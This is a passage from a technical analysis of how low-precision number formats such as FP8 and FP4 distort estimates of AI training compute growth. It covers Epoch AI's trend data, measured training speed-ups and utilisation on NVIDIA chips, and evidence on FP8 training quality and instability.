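The five-year column is the better guide to a series that began in 2020, but these figures only illustrate what a complete switch would do. To correct Epoch AI's estimate, an analyst would need to know which of the largest models used FP8 and how much more training their developers did as a result.

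The formula also compares only the start and end of a period, whereas analysts usually fit a line through many models. A step in the middle of the period tilts such a line more than a step near the end, which affects only a few points. If models are evenly spread over T years and all switch formats after a fraction s of the period, the switch multiplies the fitted annual growth by

k^(6s(1 − s)/T)

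A doubling halfway through a six-year series multiplies the fitted annual growth factor by 2^0.25 = 1.19. If the doubling comes nine-tenths of the way through, the multiplier is 2^0.09 = 1.06. A recent move to FP4 would therefore have little effect on a long-run trend at first, but a large effect on any estimate that uses only the past year or two.

Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. Even if each halving doubled the speed and models trained just as well, the combined gain would be fourfold, or about ten months of growth at fivefold a year. Kumar and colleagues warned that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large, which would cancel that gain.

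Chip makers can still speed up operations in a format without reducing its number of bits, as NVIDIA did with FP4 on Blackwell Ultra, but they can give only so much of a chip's circuitry to one format.

### What drove past growth

Epoch AI divides the growth of training compute since 2018 among three factors, using the ten largest models in its main analysis. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the length of a run 1.53x and the FLOP/s of each chip 1.41x. Total training compute grew 4.17x a year. The product of the three factors is only about 3.6x because data on each factor are missing for different models. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27x a year.

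Because the factors multiply, each one's contribution is measured by its logarithm. Chip count accounts for about two-fifths of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for slightly more than a quarter. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also identifies hardware quantity as the most important driver since 2018.

The published description of the decomposition does not specify the number format behind its FLOP/s figures, but the growth rate is about what 16-bit speeds would produce. The V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, and the H100 has one of 989. If developers moved from the V100 to the H100 between 2018 and 2024, chip speed grew 7.9-fold in six years, or by a factor of 1.41 a year. Using the H100's FP8 speed for 2024 would raise the annual factor to 1.58. The match suggests that the figures are 16-bit, but it could be a coincidence, because the models in the sample also ran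 on other chips.

Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip speed also depends on the starting year, rising from a factor of 1.4 a year to 1.6 when the analysis begins in 2017. An earlier change of number format could explain some of the difference, because most models still used FP32 then and the V100's main advantage was in 16-bit arithmetic. But chips also improved in other ways during those years, and the decomposition cannot separate the two effects.

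A full switch to FP8 over two years would raise the growth of chip speed from a factor of 1.41 a year to 2.0 while the switch lasted. Chip speed would then account for 42 percent of the growth in training compute, ahead of chip count at 32 percent and run length at 26 percent. Readers might conclude that better chips had replaced larger clusters as the main driver, even if the chips were improving at the same rate as before.

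That reading would be even worse if training did not run at the full FP8 speed. Suppose the switch doubles a chip's peak but makes training only 1.5 times as fast. Utilisation, measured against the new peak, then falls by a quarter. The decomposition leaves out utilisation, so it would attribute a doubling to the chips even though training sped up by less. Epoch AI omitted utilisation because it had figures for only 22 models, among which utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

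Run length cannot keep growing at its past rate indefinitely either. Epoch AI notes that if runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips to compensate. A forecast that extends fivefold annual growth may therefore depend on continued gains from both longer runs and new formats. If both gains stopped, growth would depend on the number of chips and their speed in a fixed format. At past rates, compute would then grow by a factor of 1.69 × 1.41 ≈ 2.4 a year.

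### Chip sales and inference capacity

Epoch AI also publishes hardware growth rates, which use an 8-bit reference format. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, it had grown about sixfold in 2023, when NVIDIA's H100 sales surged. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 included that surge.

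The move towards lower precision explains little of the growth in this series up to 2025. NVIDIA supplied more than 60 percent of the total, and the speeds of its chips relative to one another are almost the same in 8 bits as in 16. Epoch AI's sales figures count an A100 as 0.32 H100s and a B300 as 2.53, and the BF16 ratios are the same. The B300 figure uses the GB300's rating, which is 10 percent higher than the standalone chip's.

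Rubin will break this pattern. A Rubin GPU is 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 in FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16. Replacing a million GB300s in a quarter's sales with a million Rubins would therefore add more than twice as much growth to the 8-bit series as to a 16-bit one. The effect is similar per gigawatt. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design for Rubin, scaled up tenfold, reaches 7,000 exaFLOP/s in FP8, 4.9 times the H100 site's FP8 speed, and 1,600 exaFLOP/s in BF16, 2.2 times the H100 site's BF16 speed.

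As of the quarter that ended in July 2026, NVIDIA had not recognised any revenue from Rubin. Epoch AI suggests that a lull between chip generations may explain signs of slower growth in its data, although those signs are not statistically significant. The 8-bit series may well grow faster once it includes large numbers of Rubins. Developers who train in FP8 get a real but one-time gain from the extra speed, while those who stay with BF16 get less than half of the apparent increase from a GB300 to a Rubin.

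The world's estimated capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than the chip sales series. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, a difference of a factor of about 1.8. The estimate uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), designed to include memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

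The 4.6 is therefore not a growth rate for arithmetic operations and does not belong in a trend of training compute. Training is usually limited by arithmetic and inference by memory, as IFP explains, so a chip with much better memory can be far more useful for running agents without improving as much for training. The 8-bit figures of 2.5 and 2.6 are the relevant ones for the hardware available to train models, though some of that hardware will be used for inference.

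Both are well below the fivefold growth in training compute. Developers can close the gap for a while by training for longer, giving a larger share of their chips to one run or concentrating chips at a few sites. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre, in H100 equivalents, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Developers can also close the gap by moving from BF16 to FP8 or FP4, which raises the number of operations without any increase in H100 equivalents.

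### How a false jump enters a trend line

One-for-one counting records a real increase when a developer uses a faster format to perform more operations. It can also show a false jump if the analyst switches formats between models that were trained in the same one, for example by estimating an older model's operations from BF16 speeds and a newer model's from the headline FP8 or FP4 speed of an announced cluster.

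Suppose a company announces the GB300 site and later releases a model that it trained there in FP8 for 100 days, without disclosing the format or the number of parameters or tokens. An analyst who assumes FP4 at the usual utilisation would estimate 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, when the true figure is 7.4 × 10²⁷. The estimate would be three times too high, an error equal to about eight months of growth at fivefold a year. If the company had announced the site's speed with sparsity, about 9,800 exaFLOP/s, an analyst who used that figure would get an estimate four times too high.

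A few such errors can noticeably change a trend because they are likely to affect the newest models. Suppose one model is released each year for seven years, and training compute truly grows fivefold a year. Overestimating the last model's compute by a factor of three raises the fitted growth to 5.6 times a year. Overestimating the last two by the same factor raises it to 6.1, just outside Epoch AI's confidence interval. Comparing only the last correct estimate with the first incorrect one would give fifteenfold growth in a year.

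Unusual models can distort growth trends in a similar way. An earlier Epoch AI study of frontier training compute excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them would have suggested faster growth before their release and slower growth afterwards. Those two were easy to recognise as exceptions, but a closed language model whose compute was estimated using the wrong number format would look like any other point on the chart.

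A chip comparison can mislead people who read only the headline, even if it discloses that the number formats differ. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that a B300 using FP4 delivers 12 times as much inference performance per dollar as an H100. The article notes that both the hardware and the number format differ, and argues that this is the comparison that matters to a company choosing what to deploy. That is reasonable for a buyer, but the factor of 12 does not measure how much the chips themselves improved.

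Estimates from parameters and tokens avoid the false jump because they do not use a peak speed. But if the developer at the new site uses a faster format to train on three times as many tokens, the estimate triples, as it should under one-for-one counting. Growth in such a series can therefore still include the one-time step from the faster format, so an analyst forecasting future growth needs to know which formats were used.

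## How much of the quoted speed training runs obtain

Measured training runs do not reach the same share of a chip's peak in every format, although the comparison of the H100 and GB300 sites assumed that they do. The B200's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, but when NVIDIA compared the two formats on 8-billion-parameter models, training with NVFP4 was only 1.59 times as fast as with BF16.

### Why only part of a run gets faster

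Suppose matrix multiplications take up a fraction f of a run's time, and a new format makes them s times as fast. Everything else takes as long as before, so the whole run speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If multiplications account for seven hours of a ten-hour job, f is 0.7. Doubling their speed makes the job 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the job 2.1 times as fast. A sixfold increase, the ratio between the FP4 and BF16 peaks of a GB300, cuts the multiplications to 1.2 hours and makes the job 2.4 times as fast. The other work still takes three hours, so the job would be only 3.3 times as fast even if the multiplications took no time.

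The other work includes attention, normalisation, the optimiser's updates and communication between GPUs. Normalisation and the optimiser do little arithmetic on each number they read, so their speed depends mostly on memory. Attention involves large multiplications, but developers usually leave it in BF16. NVIDIA moved these multiplications to FP8 for one entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. This made attention up to 1.3 times as fast and the whole run 5 percent faster. By the formula, attention had been taking about a fifth of the time.

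Communication between GPUs can limit training speed more than arithmetic does, especially in mixture-of-experts models, where GPUs constantly send tokens to one another. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* describes a test with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model of this type, on 256 B200s. Faster communication software raised throughput from 651 to 859 tokens per second. Switching the experts' multiplications from BF16 to MXFP8 then raised it another 7 percent, to 918. The software could not yet use MXFP8 in the model's other layers, so the gain may grow.

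Low-precision training also adds work, because the program has to convert numbers into the new format before each multiplication. If conversion takes a fraction c of the original running time, the speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s + c)

If 70% of training time goes to matrix multiplications that low precision makes 4 times faster, and converting the numbers adds 5% of the original time, training runs 1.9 times faster overall, compared with 2.1 times without the conversion. Conversion takes up relatively more time when matrices are small. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes work proportional to M × N × K, while converting the two takes work proportional to M × K + K × N. For square matrices, halving the width doubles the ratio of conversion work to multiplication work. In small mixture-of-experts models, according to PyTorch, conversion can cancel the gain from low precision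 or even slow training down.

Much of the time spent on conversion goes to moving data to and from memory. A simple program writes a layer's output to memory in BF16, reads it back to find the scale factors, and writes it again in the short format. A "fused" program converts the numbers before they leave the chip. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* explains that this is harder in NVFP4 than in MXFP4 because NVFP4's extra scale factor depends on the largest number in the whole matrix. Parts of the chip that have finished their share must therefore wait for the rest. Wehrstedt adds that FP8 multiplications on Hopper chips require a particular memory layout, which forces the program to make extra copies.

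Because of these effects, the speed-up for a single operation is a poor guide to the speed-up for a whole run. PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs* reports both for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, along with the speed-up for a single layer. MXFP8 made the experts' multiplications about 1.8 times as fast as BF16, including conversion. A whole mixture-of-experts layer ran 1.43 times as fast on a single B200, and full training ran 1.2 times as fast on 256 GB200s. Using MXFP8 in more layers raised the full-training speed-up to 1.3 times. The theoretical maximum for that set-up was 1.37 times, so better software could have added little.

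### Measured speed-ups

The next table lists end-to-end results, which cover all the work in a training step. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, measured its own results. Apart from the B200 tests, these come from its *Performance Summary*, its *Performance Summary Archive* and its post on training with JAX, a software framework. PyTorch ran its tests on machines from Nebius and Crusoe, two companies that rent out NVIDIA chips. The test in PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* used early software from April 2025. For the H100, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) relied on NVIDIA's test scripts and an NVIDIA cluster. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* is by an independent author.

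| Source | Model and chip | Formats | Ratio of peaks | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (seller) | 8B models, B200 | FP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.33× |
| NVIDIA (seller) | 8B models, B200 | MXFP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.32× |
| NVIDIA (seller) | 8B models, B200 | NVFP4 over BF16 | 4× | 1.59× |
| NVIDIA (seller) | DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | MXFP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.28× |
| NVIDIA (seller) | DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | MXFP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.13× |
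| NVIDIA (seller) | Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | NVFP4 over FP8 | 3× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA (seller), JAX | Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | NVFP4 over FP8 | 3× | 1.73× |
| NVIDIA (seller) | Nemotron 3 Super, GB300 | NVFP4 over MXFP8 | 3× | 1.03× |
| Patel and Nishball | Llama 3 405B, H100 | FP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.6× |
| PyTorch | Llama 3 70B, B200 | MXFP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.22× to 1.28× |
| PyTorch | Llama 4 Scout, GB200 | MXFP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.30× |
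| PyTorch | DeepSeek-V3, B200 | MXFP8 over BF16 | 2× | 1.07× |
| *Format-Aware Fusion* | Llama 8B, GB200 | NVFP4 over BF16 | 4× | 1.47× |
| *Format-Aware Fusion* | Llama 8B, GB200 | custom MXFP4 over BF16 | 4× | 1.98× |

No run sped up by the full ratio of the peak speeds. NVIDIA's B200 results closely fit the formula with f at 0.495, which predicts that training will run 1.33 times as fast in a format with twice the speed of BF16 and 1.59 times as fast in one with four times the speed. In effect, about half of the BF16 run's time got the full benefit of each format, so even an infinitely fast format would only about double the speed of training on that model and software. The match is partly luck, because the NVFP4 run also processed larger batches and kept its last four layers in BF16.

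The speed-up from NVFP4 for Llama 3.1 405B on the GB300 depends strongly on the FP8 baseline. With NVFP4, each GPU sustained nearly the same speed in JAX (3,633 teraFLOP/s) as in NVIDIA's other software (3,575). With FP8, it sustained 2,103 in JAX and 2,646 in the other software, so the speed-up was 1.73 in JAX and 1.35 in the other software. NVIDIA's script for the JAX tests left out the random rotation that its NVFP4 method uses to protect model quality.

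That kind of protection can slow training. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, timed an 8-billion-parameter model on one GB200 with the rotation and with 16 of its 112 eligible multiplication layers in BF16. Removing both protections raised throughput by 21 percent, from 3,212 to 3,894 tokens per second. The timing covered only the forward and backward passes, so the gain in a full run would be smaller. Better software can reduce the slowdown. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, a fused rotation slowed the custom MXFP4 run by less than 2 percent.

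The custom run's speed-up of 1.98 is the largest in the table, but it does not measure the effect of the format alone, because the run processed twice as many sequences at a time on each GPU as the BF16 baseline and used heavily optimised code. It also finished with a higher loss than the slower NVFP4 run.

Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model from NVIDIA, trains only 3 percent faster with NVFP4. Such models spend much of their training time moving tokens and weights. Cursor, which trains coding models on NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, reports in *Mixture-of-Kittens* that the mixture-of-experts layer, including communication, can take more than half of training time.

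Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, also gains little. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), replacing BF16 with MXFP8 raised throughput by 12 percent. Generating answers took 24 percent less time, and updating the model took 9 percent less. A reference model that stayed in BF16 took as long as before, and copying the new weights took twice as long.

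Software updates can change training speed more than a new format does. On the GB300, DeepSeek-V3 in MXFP8 went from 1,219 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU between two of NVIDIA's 2026 releases, a gain of 35 percent. This makes it hard to tell how much of a reported gain comes from the format when the software also changed. When NVIDIA first used NVFP4 in MLPerf, performance per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B was 42 percent higher than in the previous round, but that gain includes other software improvements.

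These results also make the compute budget at which developers should switch between NVFP4 and MXFP8, covered in the discussion of quality-adjusted counting, even less certain than the scaling law alone suggests. Kim and colleagues calculated that budget with a speed-up of 1.8 for MXFP8, taken from tests of single multiplications. When they repeated the analysis with 1.6 and 1.4, NVFP4 was the better choice up to larger budgets. Every MXFP8 result in the table is below 1.4. However, Kim and colleagues also assumed that NVFP4 trains 1.67 times as fast as MXFP8, whereas NVIDIA measured 1.2 on the B200, and a smaller advantage favours MXFP8.

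### Utilisation against different peaks

A faster format usually lowers utilisation, because the peak speed rises more than the actual speed. In the H100 tests, Llama 3 405B reached about 54 percent of the BF16 peak when training in BF16 and 43 percent of the FP8 peak when training in FP8. Despite its lower utilisation, the FP8 run was 1.6 times as fast.

The table applies all three peaks to the same runs:

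| Run | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak | Share of FP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model in BF16, B200 | 1,165 | 52% | 26% | 13% |
| 8B model in FP8, B200 | 1,547 | 69% | 34% | 17% |
| 8B model in NVFP4, B200 | 1,850 | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4, GB300 | 839 | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B in NVFP4, GB300 | 3,575 | 143% | 72% | 24% |

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures every run against the BF16 peak, whatever the run's format, and notes that the result can exceed 100 percent. This convention makes it easy to compare speeds on one chip, but the percentage no longer shows how fully a run uses the FP4 circuits.

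Even a perfectly efficient "FP4" run could not reach the FP4 peak if some of its operations stayed in BF16. Suppose 80 percent of a run's operations are in FP4 and 20 percent in BF16. The highest possible speed on a GB300 is

1 / (0.8 / 15 + 0.2 / 2.5) = 7.5 petaFLOP/s

or half the FP4 peak, before any losses to memory, communication or conversion. To reach 40 percent of the peak, the run would have to achieve 80 percent of what is possible.

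### A worked estimate

Analysts often assume a utilisation of about 40 percent. That is reasonable for large BF16 runs, since Meta reached 41 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Applying the same percentage to an FP4 peak gives an estimate of total compute that is much too high.

Suppose a developer trains a model in NVFP4 on 10,000 GB300s for 60 days, or 5.18 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds. Taking 40 percent of the FP4 peak gives

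5.18 × 10¹⁰ × 15 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the model resembles Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's measured speed is a better guide:

5.18 × 10¹⁰ × 3.575 × 10¹⁵ = 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first estimate is 1.7 times too high. The second may also be too high, because short benchmarks tend to run faster than months of real training. Meta's training run reached 41 percent of the quoted speed, about three-quarters of the 54 percent that the same model reached in the H100 tests. A similar shortfall here would lower the second estimate to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

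The type of model matters even more. At the speed of Nemotron 3 Super, the same GPUs would perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the first estimate. The run would then fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whereas the first estimate was three times the threshold. An analyst who knows the chips but not the model should therefore give a wide range, and use measured FLOP/s for similar models instead of one standard percentage of the quoted speed.

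### Effects on each counting method

One-for-one counts of operations performed do not depend on how much of the quoted speed a run obtains if they are calculated from the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. At NVIDIA's measured speed of 1,413 tokens per second per GPU, the run in the example would process 73 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion parameters and 73 trillion tokens gives 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

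Estimates of capacity depend on how much of the quoted speed training runs obtain. A GB300 in FP4 has 15 times the peak speed of an H100 in BF16, but it trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama model only about 6.7 times as fast (3,575 teraFLOP/s against roughly 534). At that ratio, the GB300 site's 10.2-fold advantage per gigawatt shrinks to about 4.5-fold. NVIDIA also advertises a sevenfold gain from FP8 on Hopper to NVFP4 on the GB300, but this applies only to matrix multiplication, and training the same Llama model was 4.3 times as fast.

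Bit-weighted counting gives a B200 the same capacity in every format, but it recovers the amount of hardware a run used only if utilisation is equal across formats. In the B200 tests, each GPU performed 1,165 trillion operations per second in BF16, or 18,640 trillion when weighted by bits. In NVFP4 it performed 1,850 trillion. If a fifth of those operations were in BF16, the weighted figure would be 11,840 trillion, 36 percent lower than for the BF16 run, although training was 59 percent faster.

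Using a reference format avoids comparing FP4 with BF16, but the ratios between chips still come from peak speeds, which can overstate or understate differences in training speed. A GB300 has 2.5 times the FP8 peak of an H100, but trained Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 3.2 times as fast. Rubin's FP8 peak is 3.5 times the GB300's, but NVIDIA (2026) measured gains of 1.4 to 2 times per GPU across seven MLPerf benchmarks. Counting Rubins as H100 equivalents would therefore make them look considerably better for training than these early results suggest.

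Measured speeds give a tighter limit than quoted speeds on how much quality-adjusted counting can discount NVFP4 operations. On the B200, NVFP4 trained 1.2 times as fast as FP8, so a developer choosing between them for training efficiency alone should pick NVFP4 only if each of its operations is worth at least 84 percent of an FP8 operation. This break-even value is 74 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on the GB300 and 97 percent for Nemotron 3 Super.

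## Which formats training runs use, and what FP8 costs in quality

An outsider has to work out a training run's number format to pick the right speed for it, and many developers don't disclose the format. Several of the largest open models used FP8, and in most direct comparisons its loss was within 0.25 percent of BF16's. But some FP8 runs failed, one of them after hundreds of billions of tokens. So far, FP4 has been more common in the stored weights of finished models than in pretraining.

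### Epoch AI's study of adoption

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced the formats of notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A program searched each model's technical report and code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision" and kept the text around each match. GPT-4.1 then identified the format from these excerpts. This method worked for 272 of 837 models, about a third. Its few errors came mostly where it had to infer the format from context.

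FP16 and BF16 spread at a similar pace. Each gained its first users within two years, was used in half of new models around the third year and became the default within five. FP8 was just emerging in May 2025. Epoch AI projected that FP8 could become standard by around 2028 if it followed the same pattern, and thought 4-bit training might come next.

The study provides little information about closed models because their developers publish few details of training. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on a database of more than 1,500 models, found formats for 570 of them and saw similar trends. That check also relies on developers disclosing training details, so it has the same limitation.

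The projection also measures the share of models, but a compute trend depends on the share of operations. Early adopters of new formats were often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. If one model in ten uses FP8 and takes 20 times as much compute as each of the other nine, FP8 accounts for 20 / (20 + 9) = 69 percent of all operations.

Later developments fit this pattern. In December 2025, IFP described FP8 as the leading format for AI training but noted that most models still used 16 bits. But in 2026, about two years before FP8 was projected to become standard, NVIDIA pretrained two models in the 4-bit format NVFP4. These were Nemotron 3 Ultra and the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

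### Large pretraining runs in FP8

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was the first very large open model pretrained in FP8. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA also pretrained in FP8.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it was pretraining Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs, at 390 teraFLOP/s each. If those were H100s, the run reached about 20 percent of the FP8 peak. Meta had reached slightly more than 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU when it trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to run efficiently, so FP8 may still have helped. But the comparison shows that knowing a run used FP8 is little help in estimating how many operations each GPU performed.

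Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, came out in October 2025. Its developers report in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) that FP8 raised utilisation by roughly 15 percent.

DeepSeek's next generation is larger still. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while the Flash model has 284 billion parameters (13 billion active) and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek refers to its "existing FP8 training framework", and its model card lists both base models (the versions produced by pretraining) as "FP8 Mixed".

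The standard formula puts the Pro model's pretraining at

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is 3 percent below the EU threshold. The full total could well be above it, because this figure leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention and all later training. Under bit-weighted counting or a quality discount, a run this close to the line would need its own threshold.

### How FP8 recipes keep accuracy

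Outliers cause problems in FP8 too, though milder ones than in FP4. If a whole matrix shares one scale factor, E4M3 rounds any number smaller than about 1/460,000 of the largest to zero, and numbers below about 1/29,000 of the largest lose precision.

DeepSeek-V3 gave each group of 128 activations its own scaling factor. Ling-1T did the same for activations and gradients, and used one factor for each 128 × 128 block of weights. *To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier FP8 methods used at best one factor per row. Smaller groups also made it practical to use E4M3 throughout. Older methods switched to E5M2, which has one fewer mantissa bit, for the backward pass because gradients vary widely in size.

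According to Lee and colleagues, the fast FP8 sums that Wehrstedt found too inaccurate have 14 bits of precision. At that precision, a running total near 1,000 can change only in steps of 1/16, so adding 0.03 has no effect. DeepSeek-V3 moved its partial sums to FP32 after every four Tensor Core instructions, before many additions could be lost.

*The state of fp8 training* (Ericsson, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 kept many of the same parts in BF16 or FP32 as NVIDIA's NVFP4 method does, including attention, the output layer and the routing of tokens to experts.

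Attention can be a large exception. For a standard model without experts, Ericsson estimates that attention takes T / 8D times as many operations as the other multiplications, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model. At a width of 8,192, that is 6 percent for texts of 4,096 tokens but 100 percent for texts of 65,536 tokens. A training stage that uses texts this long may do half of its arithmetic in BF16, even if the developer calls the run FP8.

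### Measured loss gaps

The table lists direct comparisons of FP8 and BF16. Some come from reports by the developers of the large runs, including the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The others come from *FP8-LM* (2023), NVIDIA's *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), *MOSS* (2025) and *INFIR2* by Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025).

| Source | Models and training | FP8 loss compared with BF16 |
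|---|---|---|
| *FP8-LM* | GPT models with 7, 13 and 175 billion parameters | Curves almost overlap |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Two baseline models of different sizes | Within 0.25% |
| *Nemotron-H* | Several pretraining experiments | Typically less than 0.1% higher |
| *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* | 16 billion parameters (2.5 billion active), 1 trillion tokens | Within 0.1% at the end |
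| *Every Activation Boosted* | Ling-1T, 900 billion tokens | Within 0.25%, about 0.1% on average |
| *MOSS* | OLMo-7B | Curves closely align |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 160 billion further tokens | Curves nearly identical |

DeepSeek did not measure its 0.25 percent figure on DeepSeek-V3 itself, which would have required training the full model twice. The Ling-1T comparison is more informative about very large models, though it covers only 900 billion tokens.

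Even these small gaps are equivalent to losing a measurable share of the compute. For a run the size of the original Chinchilla model, the refitted scaling law from the discussion of quality-adjusted counting equates a gap of 0.1 percent with losing 7 percent of the compute, and a gap of 0.25 percent with losing 16 percent. NVIDIA's token comparison of two FP4 formats implies about half as much, 3 and 8 percent. An FP8 operation would then be worth between 0.84 and 0.97 of a BF16 operation. For a run with a hundred times the compute, the refitted law gives a loss of 14 to 31 percent for the same gaps.

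These discounts matter because the speed-ups from FP8 are also small. If the 15 percent gain for Ling-1T means training ran 15 percent faster, a 7 percent discount would make an hour of FP8 training worth about 7 percent more than an hour of BF16 training. PyTorch measured a 7 percent speed-up for DeepSeek-V3 on B200s, which the same discount would cancel.

Benchmark results are more favourable to FP8. NVIDIA trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 15 trillion tokens, one in FP8 and one in BF16, and the FP8 model scored as well or better. According to *Nemotron-H*, NVIDIA never had to train FP8 models on extra data to make up for the format. But the loss gap between the two formats widened in the last quarter of training, so a comparison that stops early can make FP8 look slightly better than it is.

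### Instability

Lee and colleagues at NAVER Cloud question whether FP8 saves money. Its faster steps help only if a run needs about as many steps as it would in BF16, without extra restarts or searches for settings that work. A developer can't check this without also training in BF16, which would cancel any savings.

Lee and colleagues first tested MS-AMP, an open-source package for FP8 training, on two small models. A 120-million-parameter Llama model learned as well in FP8 as in BF16, but the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model stayed above the BF16 baseline even after six times as many steps. They suspect cleaner data helped the Llama model, but the two models also had different architectures, so the tests can't separate the effect of data from that of architecture.

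In another experiment, they removed mantissa bits from BF16, which has seven, while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for 5,000 steps. Training broke down with three or four bits. With five it continued, but small changes in the model's outputs raised the loss more sharply. The measure of this sharpness rose to 0.63, compared with 0.22 for ordinary BF16. This is some evidence against FP8, whose E4M3 format also has three mantissa bits, but the simulation was harsher than FP8 training in two ways. It cut off the extra bits instead of rounding, which makes numbers too small on average, and it shortened the outputs of each multiplication, which FP8 recipes usually leave in BF16. It was less harsh in another way, because it kept BF16's full range.

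BF16 training was also sometimes unstable. Among short GPT-2 runs that differed only in their random seed, 18 of 188 BF16 runs diverged, while none of the 70 TF32 runs did. TF32 is an NVIDIA format with three more mantissa bits than BF16. Quality-adjusted counts include every BF16 operation at full value, which may be slightly too high.

DeepSeek-V3 appeared while Lee and colleagues were preparing their paper, and they took its elaborate recipe as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods had not been good enough. That reading is fair, but it limits their criticism, because their experiments with real FP8 used one of those earlier methods.

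Wang and colleagues tested a recipe closer to DeepSeek's, with one scale factor per block of weights and finer scaling for activations. They continued pretraining two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens, and compared the smaller one with a BF16 run. After fine-tuning, the FP8 and BF16 versions scored within a point of each other on two sets of competition math problems and a coding test. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the FP8 version scored 29.5 percent and the BF16 version 31.9 percent. FP8 cut training time by up to 22 percent.

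This is encouraging but answers only part of the objection, because the Qwen models had already been pretrained and the test skipped the early phase that Lee and colleagues studied. The test may also have been too short to reveal later problems. Ericsson describes a study in which FP8 training of a Llama 2 model failed at about 200 billion tokens, after weights in one type of layer, SwiGLU, became aligned and produced large outliers. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the layer's outputs before rounding them, and then trained stably on up to 2 trillion tokens.

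*Apertus* (2025) reports similar trouble in a production run. The developers switched the 8-billion-parameter version of their open model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Throughput rose by 26 percent, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second on each GPU, and the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training looked stable for 300 billion tokens. Then the loss rose much further, and the developers went back to the earlier state and gave up on FP8 for that run.

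At those speeds, FP8 takes 21 percent less time per token. Repeating 300 billion tokens after such a failure wastes as much time as FP8 would save over about 1.1 trillion successful tokens. One late failure can therefore cancel much of the time saved, as Lee and colleagues warned. The Apertus team used a recipe with one scale factor per matrix, so its experience is weaker evidence against the finer scaling used in DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-1T.

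Extending FP8 to attention causes a new version of the same problem. Adding a constant to all of a token's attention scores leaves its attention unchanged, so the gradients of those scores should sum to zero. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common shortcut breaks this rule in FP8, because the forward and backward passes round the same quantities differently. The error did little harm to a model with 569 million parameters. A model with 1.67 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, ended with a validation loss of 1.897, a third higher than the 1.418 reached with BF16 attention. At 5.29 billion parameters, the problem started earlier.

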